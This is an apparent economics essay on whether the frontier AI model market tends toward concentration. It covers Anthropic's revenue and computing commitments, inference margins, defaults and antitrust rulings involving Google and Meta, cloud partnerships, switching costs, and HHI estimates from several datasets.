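Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing costs were only 4.3 times as high. If every lab had grown like this, the market would have gained room for more competitors. But Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from its rivals, and between the second and third quarters its computing costs grew faster than its revenue, by 78 percent compared with 47 percent.

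Anthropic's contracts suggest that its costs will keep rising. Its October filing listed seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion. Tully reports that 70 percent of this, about $441 billion, was non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The November amendment covered more agreements and gave a total of about $895.4 billion, though some of that may be cancellable. According to Sacra, Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the total before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its computing costs in the third quarter were running at about $39 billion a year.

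Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic will need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup this spending. Raising the money is itself a barrier. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. That is less than the $69.8 billion in payments due under its contracts in the year after September 2026.

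Anthropic has also given investors a reason to expect research spending to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is not strong evidence by itself. But a lab that believes it must not fall behind in research has reason to keep spending as long as its rivals do, and Sutton's theory describes this kind of pressure.

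Frontier AI therefore looks closer to Sutton's case than to one where technology sets a constant fixed cost. The main doubt is whether labs have to stay at the frontier, since a follower can train a slightly weaker model far more cheaply. The market could have room for only three or four labs at the frontier but many more just behind it.

### Is inference nearly free?

Many of the natural-monopoly arguments assume that a trained model costs very little to run. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the 2023 version of Vipra and Korinek's paper, calls the marginal cost "very low", and the RAND report treats inference costs as less significant than fixed costs. A short chatbot answer did cost very little to produce. But a tenth of a cent is still a high cost if the customer pays only an eighth of a cent, and small costs add up across hundreds of millions of users. Goldstein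 and Salib also say that asking a model a question is cheap, yet they estimate that OpenAI spends perhaps $5 billion a year on inference, five times their figure for training GPT-5.

Anthropic's $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing does not settle the matter, because it is not a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The computing figure also includes the cost of training new models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO*. If all $5.6 billion of second-quarter computing had gone on serving customers, the margin would have been 52 percent before other direct costs. If half went on training, the margin was about 76 percent.

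The leaked 2025 figures suggest that training took a little over half of Anthropic's computing costs. They include a gross margin of 40 percent, which on revenue of $4.6 billion implies that serving customers cost about $2.8 billion. Adding $4.1 billion for training brings the total to $6.9 billion. Anthropic's actual computing costs that year were about $7.4 billion, judging by the first nine months and Tully's ratio for the fourth quarter, which is close enough to make the leaked figures plausible.

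The margin has probably risen since. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses a figure of 85%. If that is a gross margin, the cost of serving customers has fallen from 60 cents per dollar of revenue, which is clearly a large cost, to 15 cents. Anthropic would then look more like an ordinary software company, and the traditional argument about scale would apply fairly well.

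High margins are also evidence about competition. In the Cournot model, N equal firms each earn a margin over marginal cost of 1/N, so five equal labs would each earn 20 percent. Even a 40 percent margin is more than the 33 percent that three equal labs would each earn. Since several labs compete with Anthropic, its customers must see important differences between the labs' products or find it hard to switch.

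These margins allow a rough estimate of how many labs the market can support. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing costs went on training, it was spending on training at an annual rate of about $20 billion, not counting researchers' pay. In the Cournot model, customers would have to spend $180 billion a year to support three labs with that fixed cost, and $500 billion to support five. If each lab could instead keep a 60 percent margin however many rivals it had, $100 billion a year would support three and about $170 billion would support five. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $68 billion a year.

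The marginal cost also changes with demand. While a lab has unused computing capacity that it has already paid for, serving one more customer costs it almost nothing, but once that capacity is full, it has to find more at short notice. Anthropic said that its short-term computing capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so the extra requests it served in the third quarter probably cost more than average. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that once a firm's ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first could.

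### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. An agent calls a model repeatedly as it reads files, makes changes and checks the results. Both use many more tokens than a simple chatbot.

Sacra reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. At those prices, a question and answer of 500 tokens each would cost a customer about 1.2 cents, or about 21 cents if the model first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning. An agent that made 50 calls to fix a software bug, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time, would cost $9, although discounts for rereading the same text would reduce this. Sacra also describes a project in which about 950 of Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data.

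A higher cost per task doesn't necessarily mean a lower margin. Customers who pay by usage provided 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so longer tasks usually bring in more revenue. Subscriptions, which provided the other 21 percent, put margins at greater risk because a subscriber can use more computing power, up to the plan's limit, without paying more.

Goldstein and Salib object that earlier analyses, including those by RAND and by Korinek and Vipra, predate reasoning models. Their objection is mainly about training. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so progress depends less on data from users and more on how many good practice tasks a lab's engineers can build. This is a strong argument against the idea that the lab with the most users will pull ahead because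 it has the most data, but a weaker one against economies of scale, because building the tasks and running the training are fixed costs too.

In the model N = √(S/F), the marginal cost of inference, c, does not affect the number of labs, because labs pass it on to customers, who spend the same total but buy less. However, a higher marginal cost reduces a small lab's relative disadvantage. Suppose two labs each have fixed costs of $4 billion, and one performs 10 billion tasks a year while the other performs 2 billion. If each task costs 10 cents to run, their average costs are 50 cents and $2.10, so the small lab's are more than four times as high. If each task costs $2 to run, the averages are $2.40 and $4.00, so the small lab's are only two-thirds higher.

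Reasoning may also weaken the pressure that Sutton described. Avner Shaked and Sutton showed in 1983 that a market stays concentrated as it grows only if better quality comes mainly from higher fixed costs. Training a better model is a fixed cost, which a lab pays once however many customers it has. Letting a model reason for longer also improves its answers, but this adds to the cost of every request, and a small lab can do it at a similar cost per request. The small lab still needs a model that reasons well, though, and training one is a fixed cost.

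## Can control of distribution, cloud computing or data decide who wins?

A lab with an excellent model still has to get computing power and reach customers, and other companies often control both. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that innovators often lose out to firms that own "complementary assets", the other things needed to make money from an invention, such as factories, sales networks and trusted brands. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applied this argument to AI. It predicted that a few leading firms would control the most important models, and that most newcomers would have to build applications on top of them, as app developers do on smartphones.

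Azoulay and colleagues don't expect secrecy to protect the leaders for long. In March 2023, someone leaked the parameters of Meta's Llama model online, and start-ups and academics quickly built on it. About 30 percent of the language models those groups introduced by the end of the year used Llama or its direct descendants. But customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired because they have the brands and the distribution.

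They list six complementary assets in AI: computing, the systems that deliver a model to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data and feedback from users. Each of these gives its owner less power if a lab can get the same thing from someone else.

### Defaults and bundles

Suppose 60 percent of phone owners never change the assistant that comes with their phone. If the other 40 percent split evenly between the default and an equally good rival, the default has 80 percent of users. If the rival is better and wins 90 percent of the people who choose, the default still has 64 percent. A default can therefore produce a very concentrated market in which quality matters less than in Rosen's theory.

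Bundling can have a similar effect. Suppose assistants A and B each cost $15 a month, and a worker values A at $20 and B at $30. The worker buys B. If the worker's office software already includes A at no extra charge, B adds only $10 of value for $15, so the worker doesn't buy it.

The main American legal case about defaults concerns Google's search engine. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he extended the remedies to generative AI. According to the Department of Justice, Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, or require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to license another Google app. Google also can't stop a partner from distributing a rival's generative AI product, according to the text of the ruling in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*. The ban on exclusive contracts lasts six years.

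Google may still pay to be the default if the deal is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. This is a large exception, because although a rival can bid for the default every year, it has to outbid a company with the profits of a search monopoly. *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, the campaign group Economic Liberties' summary of its arguments to the appeals court, alleges that Google has been paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones.

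Both sides have appealed, so the rules on Gemini could still change. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding or, failing that, the orders to share search data and results with competitors, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026.

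Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Gemini would power Siri, the iPhone's assistant. Economic Liberties puts the price at $1 billion. The new Siri, which Apple presented in June, runs on a custom Gemini model, and Apple says it never stores users' data (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). It is not the Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). People still use an Apple product, so Apple could probably replace the model later without most of them changing their habits. This gives Google much less control than a default Gemini app would.

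In Europe, the main dispute is about WhatsApp. Until January 2026, its users could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, then shut out every general-purpose assistant but its own. It later offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

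On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta could face fines of up to 10 percent of annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the order would give some of the world's largest companies a paid product for free.

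The Commission published its full reasoning in October. It rejected Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. It is easier to believe that Luzia needs WhatsApp than that ChatGPT does, because ChatGPT already has a huge audience of its own. The order is also provisional. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's conduct as an infringement only "at first sight".

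### Cloud companies and chipmakers

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had 74 percent of the global cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for GPUs, the chips most labs use, according to the OECD. The three cloud providers also invest in labs, resell the labs' models and build competing models.

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases consultation rights or some exclusivity. The labs had also agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

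This kind of deal gives cloud companies an advantage over other investors. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, which must spend $4 billion of it on the company's computing. If that computing costs $2 billion to provide, the cloud company's shares in the lab cost it only $3 billion. An investor without data centres would pay the full $5 billion.

The report warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it more expensive for labs to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. It did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law. A cloud company that builds its own models has some reason to put other labs last when computing power is scarce. But it also earns money from those labs, and they may move to a competing cloud if it treats them badly. Anthropic's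 partnerships with both Amazon and Google give it some protection.

The OECD also warns about the opposite problem, in which developers give only a few large companies access to their most capable models. A bank or security firm without access would then be at a disadvantage in its own market.

Cloud companies also control a sales channel. Large businesses often buy models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure marketplace (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A marketplace that offers several labs' models makes it easier for customers to switch labs, but may make them more dependent on the cloud company.

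### Data from use

A data flywheel is a feedback loop in which a product improves as people use it, and so attracts more use. In AI, a lab can learn from users' requests and corrections to train a better model. Azoulay and colleagues include the flywheel among their six assets, but they say it is too early to tell whether it will favour the labs with the most users. The flywheel probably matters less now that labs train their models largely on practice tasks.

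The customer can learn too. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a company that adapts a lab's model for its own application. In the first period, it has only one lab to choose from. In the second, a rival lab offers an equally capable model at the same price. By then, the company's staff know the first model's strengths and weaknesses, so they can adapt it more cheaply than the rival's. However, the first lab may have published tools and technical details that also make the rival's model easier to adapt.

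Let Q be how much people used the application in the first period, k how much the company learned from each unit of use, and η how open the first lab was. If reaching a certain quality would otherwise cost C, then in the second period

cost of staying = C/(1 + kQ)

cost of switching = C/(1 + η)

and the company stays if kQ is at least as large as η. Suppose C is $100,000, kQ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. Staying costs about $67,000 and switching about $77,000, so the company stays.

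The result changes if some of the experience carries over to the rival's model, a case that Xu and colleagues study in an extension. If half of it does, the $77,000 cost of switching is divided by another 1.25, to about $62,000, and the company leaves even though it has learned just as much. Usage data therefore protects a lab only to the extent that what the customer learns is specific to that lab's models.

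The first lab can anticipate this when it chooses its fee and how much to publish. It has three possible strategies, and one of the paper's numerical examples gives these results:

| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness (η) | Customer's later choice | Lab's revenue over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2.0 | 0.55 | Leaves | 24.8 |
| Defend | 2.0 | 0.32 | Stays | 36.1 |
| Dominate | 0.8 | 0.38 | Stays | 25.9 |

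Here the lab does best by defending, which means keeping its fee high and publishing less. If the customer learned much less from each use, the lab would do better to publish everything, charge a high fee and let the customer leave. If learning were much stronger, the lab could do better by charging a low fee at first, because the extra use builds up experience that keeps the customer later.

Forcing labs to be open can backfire. A lab that would have charged a low fee to keep its customer may be unable to keep that customer under full openness, so it charges a high fee while it can. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the harm from less adaptation in the first period exceeds the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if experience carries over between models.

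The model assumes the two labs' AI models are equally capable. In the example, staying saves the company only about $10,000, so a rival whose AI model could do important new work would probably win the customer anyway. Nobody can say how common this kind of lock-in is without measuring k. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing how teams with different amounts of experience with a model perform on new adaptation tasks.

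### Switching costs and multihoming

Customers have reasons besides experience to stay with a supplier. A chatbot may have stored a user's preferences and past projects. A company that uses agents has to connect them to its files and software, decide what each agent may do and test the results. Its security staff may have to approve a new supplier before that work begins. The OECD warns that security concerns could raise switching costs further and favour large companies that can sell AI and security together.

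Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one lab's models, and a rival would charge 20 percent less for the same work. If testing and approval cost $300,000, switching takes 18 months to pay for itself. That is a long time in a market where the best model can change every few months. But frequent change also gives customers a reason to design their systems so they can swap models. Cursor, a coding tool, already combines models from several labs.

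VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, which Marshall reports, covered 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. Of these, 75 used OpenAI's agent platform, 65 used Google's, 45 used Anthropic's and 31 used Microsoft's. These figures add up to 216, so some organisations must have used more than one platform. But 69 percent of the organisations using OpenAI's platform called it their primary one, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's. Companies may therefore try several suppliers while building most of their agents on one.

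Many of them seem to want to keep their options open. Among survey respondents, 26 percent expected to control their agents through an AI provider's managed service by the end of 2026, while 33 percent expected to combine a provider's tools with outside ones. Their most common worry about giving a provider control, chosen by 28 percent, was inflexibility across models and tools. The survey is small and its respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are rough. The leading platform also changed in three successive surveys, but so did the sample, so the changes are not good evidence of switching.

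Spending data give better evidence. On OpenRouter, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. This shows that customers can move a lot of spending when switching is easy, as it is on OpenRouter. It is weaker evidence of how easily a bank could switch if its agents had taken a year to build and approve.

### How well has the prediction held up?

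The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is the main evidence against the idea that established technology companies would confine newcomers to building applications. Neither started with its own cloud business or operating system, yet both have become large businesses selling leading models. They needed computing power from the established companies, but several were willing to supply it, and complementary assets such as this are a weaker barrier when their owners compete to rent them out.

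Azoulay and colleagues allowed that new firms might come to dominate if the most important assets turned out to be ones that nobody controlled yet. But this makes their theory hard to test, because it then predicts a concentrated market without predicting who will lead it. High fixed costs would also produce a concentrated market, so concentration alone can't show that complementary assets are the cause.

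Google is a better test because it has nearly everything on the list, including its own chips, cloud, phone software and browser. These assets have helped it reach an enormous number of consumers. But in the September spending data that Marshall discusses, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for first place among business customers. Spending data probably understate Google's position, since they can miss AI that comes free with other products. In VentureBeat's survey, Google was second, with 24 percent of primary platforms. Even so, controlling distribution has not put Google first with businesses, which are more likely than consumers to compare products before choosing.

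Apple's experience is further evidence that distribution can't replace a good model. Apple controls access to every iPhone, but it still had to get the model behind Siri from a competitor.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition might be a "rogue" giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals, and their candidate was Meta. However, Xu and colleagues note that Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the parameters. Alibaba now plays much of the "rogue" role. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from its open-weight Qwen family.

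### Do the profits go to labs or their suppliers?

Even a lab that wins most of the customers may not keep most of the profit. Suppose customers will pay $100 for AI work that takes $30 of computing and $10 of other costs, leaving $60 to divide. If many labs have to buy from one cloud company, it can charge them up to $90 for the computing and take the whole $60. If many cloud companies compete to supply one outstanding lab, the lab keeps the $60. If labs and cloud companies both face strong competition, the price falls to $40 and customers save the $60.

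The labs pay a great deal of money to suppliers, according to their accounts. Anthropic, for example, spent 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 on computing and infrastructure. But most of this may not be profit for the suppliers, who have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. The five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to the OECD, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026.

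The premium that Anthropic paid for computing at short notice is better evidence of suppliers' bargaining power. Suppliers can charge high prices during a shortage, but they would lose some of that power if the shortage ended. Customers have also gained from falling prices. The OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, although some of that fall must reflect lower costs.

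Companies that control distribution may be in a stronger position than labs or cloud companies. According to Economic Liberties, Apple pays Google $1 billion for Gemini, but Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to protect its position in search. The two deals are not directly comparable, because search brings in advertising revenue. Still, Apple could have bought a capable model from several labs, while only Apple can sell Google the default search position on the iPhone.

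Labs and suppliers are also not fully separate, because some suppliers own part of the labs. Amazon and Google will gain as shareholders if Anthropic becomes very profitable, and they can gain as suppliers if computing costs absorb the profit instead.

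## How concentrated is the market today?

How concentrated the market looks depends on which part of it we examine and whether we measure spending or tokens. Businesses can use AI models through an API, which lets their software send requests to another company's. In 2026 Google received only 9 percent of what businesses spent this way, according to Menlo Ventures' annual report on business spending, *2026* (2026). Yet Google probably processes about half of the world's tokens. At its 2026 developer conference, it reported processing 3.2 quadrillion a month. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates the worldwide total at 5 to 7 quadrillion, which would put Google's share between 46 and 64 percent.

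### Choosing the market

Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether a single company that controlled all the products in it could profitably raise their prices. If customers would switch to another product, the market should include that product too. By this test, AI probably has several markets. A bank that has built a model into its fraud checks can't replace it with a consumer chatbot, and most chatbot users have no use for an API.

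Spending shows which labs earn the money to train their next models. Token counts show whose models process the most text, but they count a token from a tiny model the same as one from the best model. Google's count also covers all of its products, including some whose users never chose an AI model, so it is a poor guide to what customers prefer.

Market shares are hardest to measure for consumer chatbots. Many users pay nothing, so revenue figures don't include them. One person can also use several apps, so the labs' user counts overlap and can't be used to calculate an HHI. Even a switch from one model to another may not be the user's choice, because labs usually change the default model in their own apps when they release a new one, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out.

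Menlo estimates that businesses spend $34 billion on AI for coding, of which $24 billion goes to the labs' own coding agents, up from $1 billion a year earlier. The rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, so the labs' share rose from about 22 percent to 71 percent. If two labs split the $24 billion equally, they would add about 2,490 points to the HHI for coding, and an equal three-way split would add about 1,660. The labs also receive some of the other $10 billion indirectly, because the makers of independent coding tools such as Cursor pay to use their models.

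### Two opposite trends

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the inference market became much less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, fell 54 percent, from 4,558 to 2,086. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, went from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. The four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95 to 81 percent.

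Menlo's figures for API spending point the other way. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives shares for earlier years, and its 2025 figures match Menlo's.

| Share of business spending on APIs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 69% | 88% | 95% |
| HHI (at least) | 2,693 | 2,770 | 4,067 |

The last row gives minimum values because it leaves out the other sellers. They make little difference in 2026, since the HHI would rise only to 4,092 even if one firm held the remaining 5 percent. In 2023, one firm holding the remaining 31 percent would have raised the HHI to 3,654, so concentration may have fallen between 2023 and 2025. It clearly rose from 2025 to 2026.

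Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Du's data consist of prices and technical records, which don't show how much each lab sold. Du acknowledges using a proxy to estimate market shares but doesn't describe it. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's share. The square of that share fell from 4,225 to 1,156, which is more than the whole index fell, so the other firms' contribution must have risen. Other estimates of OpenAI's share in 2023 are much lower than 65 percent. The table above gives 50 percent for that year, and Korinek and Vipra put it at 39 percent at the end of the year, though each estimate covers a somewhat different market.

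Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in Anthropic looking successful, but Anthropic's accounts make the figures plausible. Menlo estimates total business spending on using AI at $177 billion by September 2026, with 69 percent of it, or about $122 billion, going to frontier labs. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, or 56 percent of that $122 billion. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic also sells to consumers and Menlo's total may not be an annual rate.

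### How both trends could be real

Concentration can fall by one measure while it rises by another. Suppose three labs process 30, 30 and 40 percent of all tokens, and charge $10, $2 and $1 per million. By tokens, the HHI is 3,400. But the first lab earns 75 percent of the revenue, the second 15 percent and the third 10 percent, so by spending the HHI is 5,950. If customers then send more simple work to a variety of cheap models and spend more on the first lab's best model, the token HHI can fall while the spending HHI rises.

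Borri and colleagues had access to OpenRouter's records of what customers actually paid, which Demirer and colleagues did not. Between January 2024 and April 2026, concentration among labs on OpenRouter fell by 26 percent when measured by tokens but rose by 72 percent when measured by spending. By April 2026, open-weight models processed 48 percent of the tokens but accounted for only 15 percent of the spending.

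The table below compares the four measures. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the final HHI, which is the number of equally large firms that would produce that HHI.

| Measure | HHI at start | HHI at end | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du's estimates, early 2023 to early 2026 | 4,558 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| OpenRouter tokens, January 2024 to April 2026 | 1,509 | 1,117 | 9.0 |
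| OpenRouter spending, January 2024 to April 2026 | 1,996 | 3,436 | 2.9 |
| Business API spending, 2025 to 2026 | 2,770 | 4,067 | 2.5 |

Du's estimates may be closer to shares of usage than shares of spending. They give DeepSeek alone 13 percent, while Menlo finds that all open-source models have 19 percent of business usage but only 4 percent of spending. Du also starts in early 2023, when OpenAI had few serious competitors. Concentration could easily have fallen from that peak and then risen after 2025.

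OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It handled about 2 percent of the world's tokens in May 2026, and it had far fewer customers when the series began. It also leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* notes. Menlo's figures should represent those companies better. Spending became more concentrated in both datasets, so the trend is probably real.

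Spending is the better measure for the superstar question, because the theory is about how much revenue goes to the leading sellers. Token counts are more useful for judging how widely people use each lab's models, but a few busy applications can distort the totals, since Menlo reports that agents now generate 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter.

### Is an HHI of 2,086 high?

Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" at 2,086. That label comes from older US merger guidelines, which set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800, where it had been from 1982 to 2010. By that standard, all of Du's figures are in the highly concentrated range. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the heads of the two agencies that review mergers told their staff to keep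 using the 2023 guidelines, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes them as still shaping merger reviews.

A high HHI isn't illegal, but it makes mergers harder. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. Anthropic has 55 percent of the market, so buying a lab with 1 percent would add 110 points. Anthropic could still try to rebut the presumption, or argue that the market should include more than business APIs.

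### More developers, but few large sellers

The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier" of models that offer the best performance for their price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years.

These eight labs may not all compete for the same customers. A lab can reach the frontier by having the most capable model on the market, or by having a much weaker one whose capability no rival offers for less. If eight labs had equal sales, the HHI would be 1,250, far below either figure for spending. The OECD itself calls the market "highly oligopolistic", but notes that models usually stay on the frontier for only a few months.

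Most of the new developers release open-weight models. By December 2025, OpenRouter had 75 creators of open-source models and 10 of closed ones, according to Demirer and colleagues. The number of closed-model creators hadn't changed since April. Entering the market therefore seems much easier for a company that gives its model away than for one that hopes to recover its training costs by selling exclusive access.

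### The same leaders, but not the same leader

Businesses have concentrated their spending on the same three labs, but the labs' ranking has changed. OpenAI had more than four times Anthropic's share in 2023, but Anthropic was well ahead by 2025. The minimum HHI barely moved between those years because the index depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which firm holds them.

The lead changed even faster on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google passed 40 percent around the middle of the year with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage that month. The same ten had about 30 percent in September, and none of them were available in February.

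Borri and colleagues measured turnover among the top ten labs and the top ten models by spending in early 2026. After 12 weeks, an average of 80 percent of the labs were still in the top ten, compared with 35 percent of the models. Labs keep their places partly by replacing their own models. The measure does not track rank within the top ten, so a lab could fall from first place to tenth without affecting it.

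Market share can change a lot even when few customers leave their supplier. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11 percent of business teams changed their AI supplier in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* similarly reports that new models rarely take much demand from other labs' models.

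Growth can explain the rest. Suppose lab A has sales of $60 million and lab B has $40 million. The market then grows to $500 million, and B wins 70 percent of the new spending. A's sales triple to $180 million, but its share falls from 60 to 36 percent, even though it has lost no customers. The same may have happened to Google. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI overall grew 5.4-fold. If API spending grew as much, Google's API sales more than doubled while its share fell from 21 to 9 percent.

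Payment data also suggest that companies add suppliers more often than they replace them. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, tracks more than 70,000 American organisations. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gives Anthropic a "market share" of almost 44 percent in July 2026 and OpenAI about 40 percent. These are almost certainly the percentages of organisations that paid each lab, because only about 56 percent paid for any AI. At least 28 percent of organisations must therefore have paid both labs, which is half of those that paid for AI.

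Kitson concludes that companies regularly switch suppliers. But both labs had gained customers since May, when their figures were 41 and 39 percent, so these numbers are better evidence of companies adding suppliers than of switching. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies, and the data miss large corporations that use other payment systems.

OpenRouter's records show that about 70 percent of accounts have used at least two suppliers' models, but only 36 percent of applications used more than one model in April 2026. Developers seem to try several labs' models and then usually choose one for each product. That makes it fairly easy for a lab to get a rival's customers to try its models, but much harder to replace the rival's model in an existing product.

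The spending figures fit a superstar market better than the token figures do. OpenAI led with 50 percent of business API spending in 2023, and a different lab led with 55 percent in 2026. But in a pure superstar market, a lab that fell behind would lose nearly all of its share, whereas OpenAI kept 27 percent after losing the lead and has since recovered slightly.

### A few customers provide much of the revenue

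The labs also depend heavily on a small number of very large customers. Ramp's data show that 1 percent of customers provide 80 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business revenue, according to 许, in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to the research firm YipitData, Anthropic's top 1 percent of customers provided a smaller share, 46 percent of revenue in August, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The two figures probably differ because they come from different samples.

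According to Anthropic's prospectus, two unnamed customers together provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $1 billion.

A single such customer switching providers could noticeably change the whole market. Suppose a customer that provides 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue moved all of its spending to OpenAI. Anthropic's 2026 API share would fall from 55 to about 48 percent, and OpenAI's would rise from 31 to about 38 percent. The minimum HHI would fall from 4,067 to about 3,840.

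A customer that large can bargain for a lower price by threatening to leave, even if the lab supplying it dominates the market. A small company can't do this, so it benefits only if the lab cuts prices for everyone, and a lab that negotiates privately with its biggest customers doesn't have to do that.

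## Will the leaders' advantage last, or will it be copied?

Customers can bargain with a leading lab only while another lab sells something nearly as good. So far, followers have stayed within months of the leaders, because copying an advance costs much less than making it. But the leaders now use their own models to do AI research, which could let them widen their lead.

### How followers catch up

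Suppose a lab tries ten new training methods at $50 million each, and one works. The lab has spent $500 million to find it, but a follower that learns which method worked can use it for $50 million. The follower might read about the method in a published paper or hire someone who worked on it. Researchers who change jobs can't legally take code or documents with them, but they remember which nine methods failed.

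*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that followers can copy almost everything the leading labs have. The labs' training data comes mostly from the public internet, and researchers have published many of the key techniques. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched or beat OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. R1's underlying model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the computing it needs.

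That comparison exaggerates the saving. The $6 million excludes the cost of earlier experiments, as such figures usually do. R1 also matched a model that OpenAI had already released, while Amodei was predicting the cost of models not yet built. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, although Grogan declared in March 2026 that application companies were displacing the labs. Followers can copy a lab's methods without winning its customers, at least while the lab keeps releasing better models.

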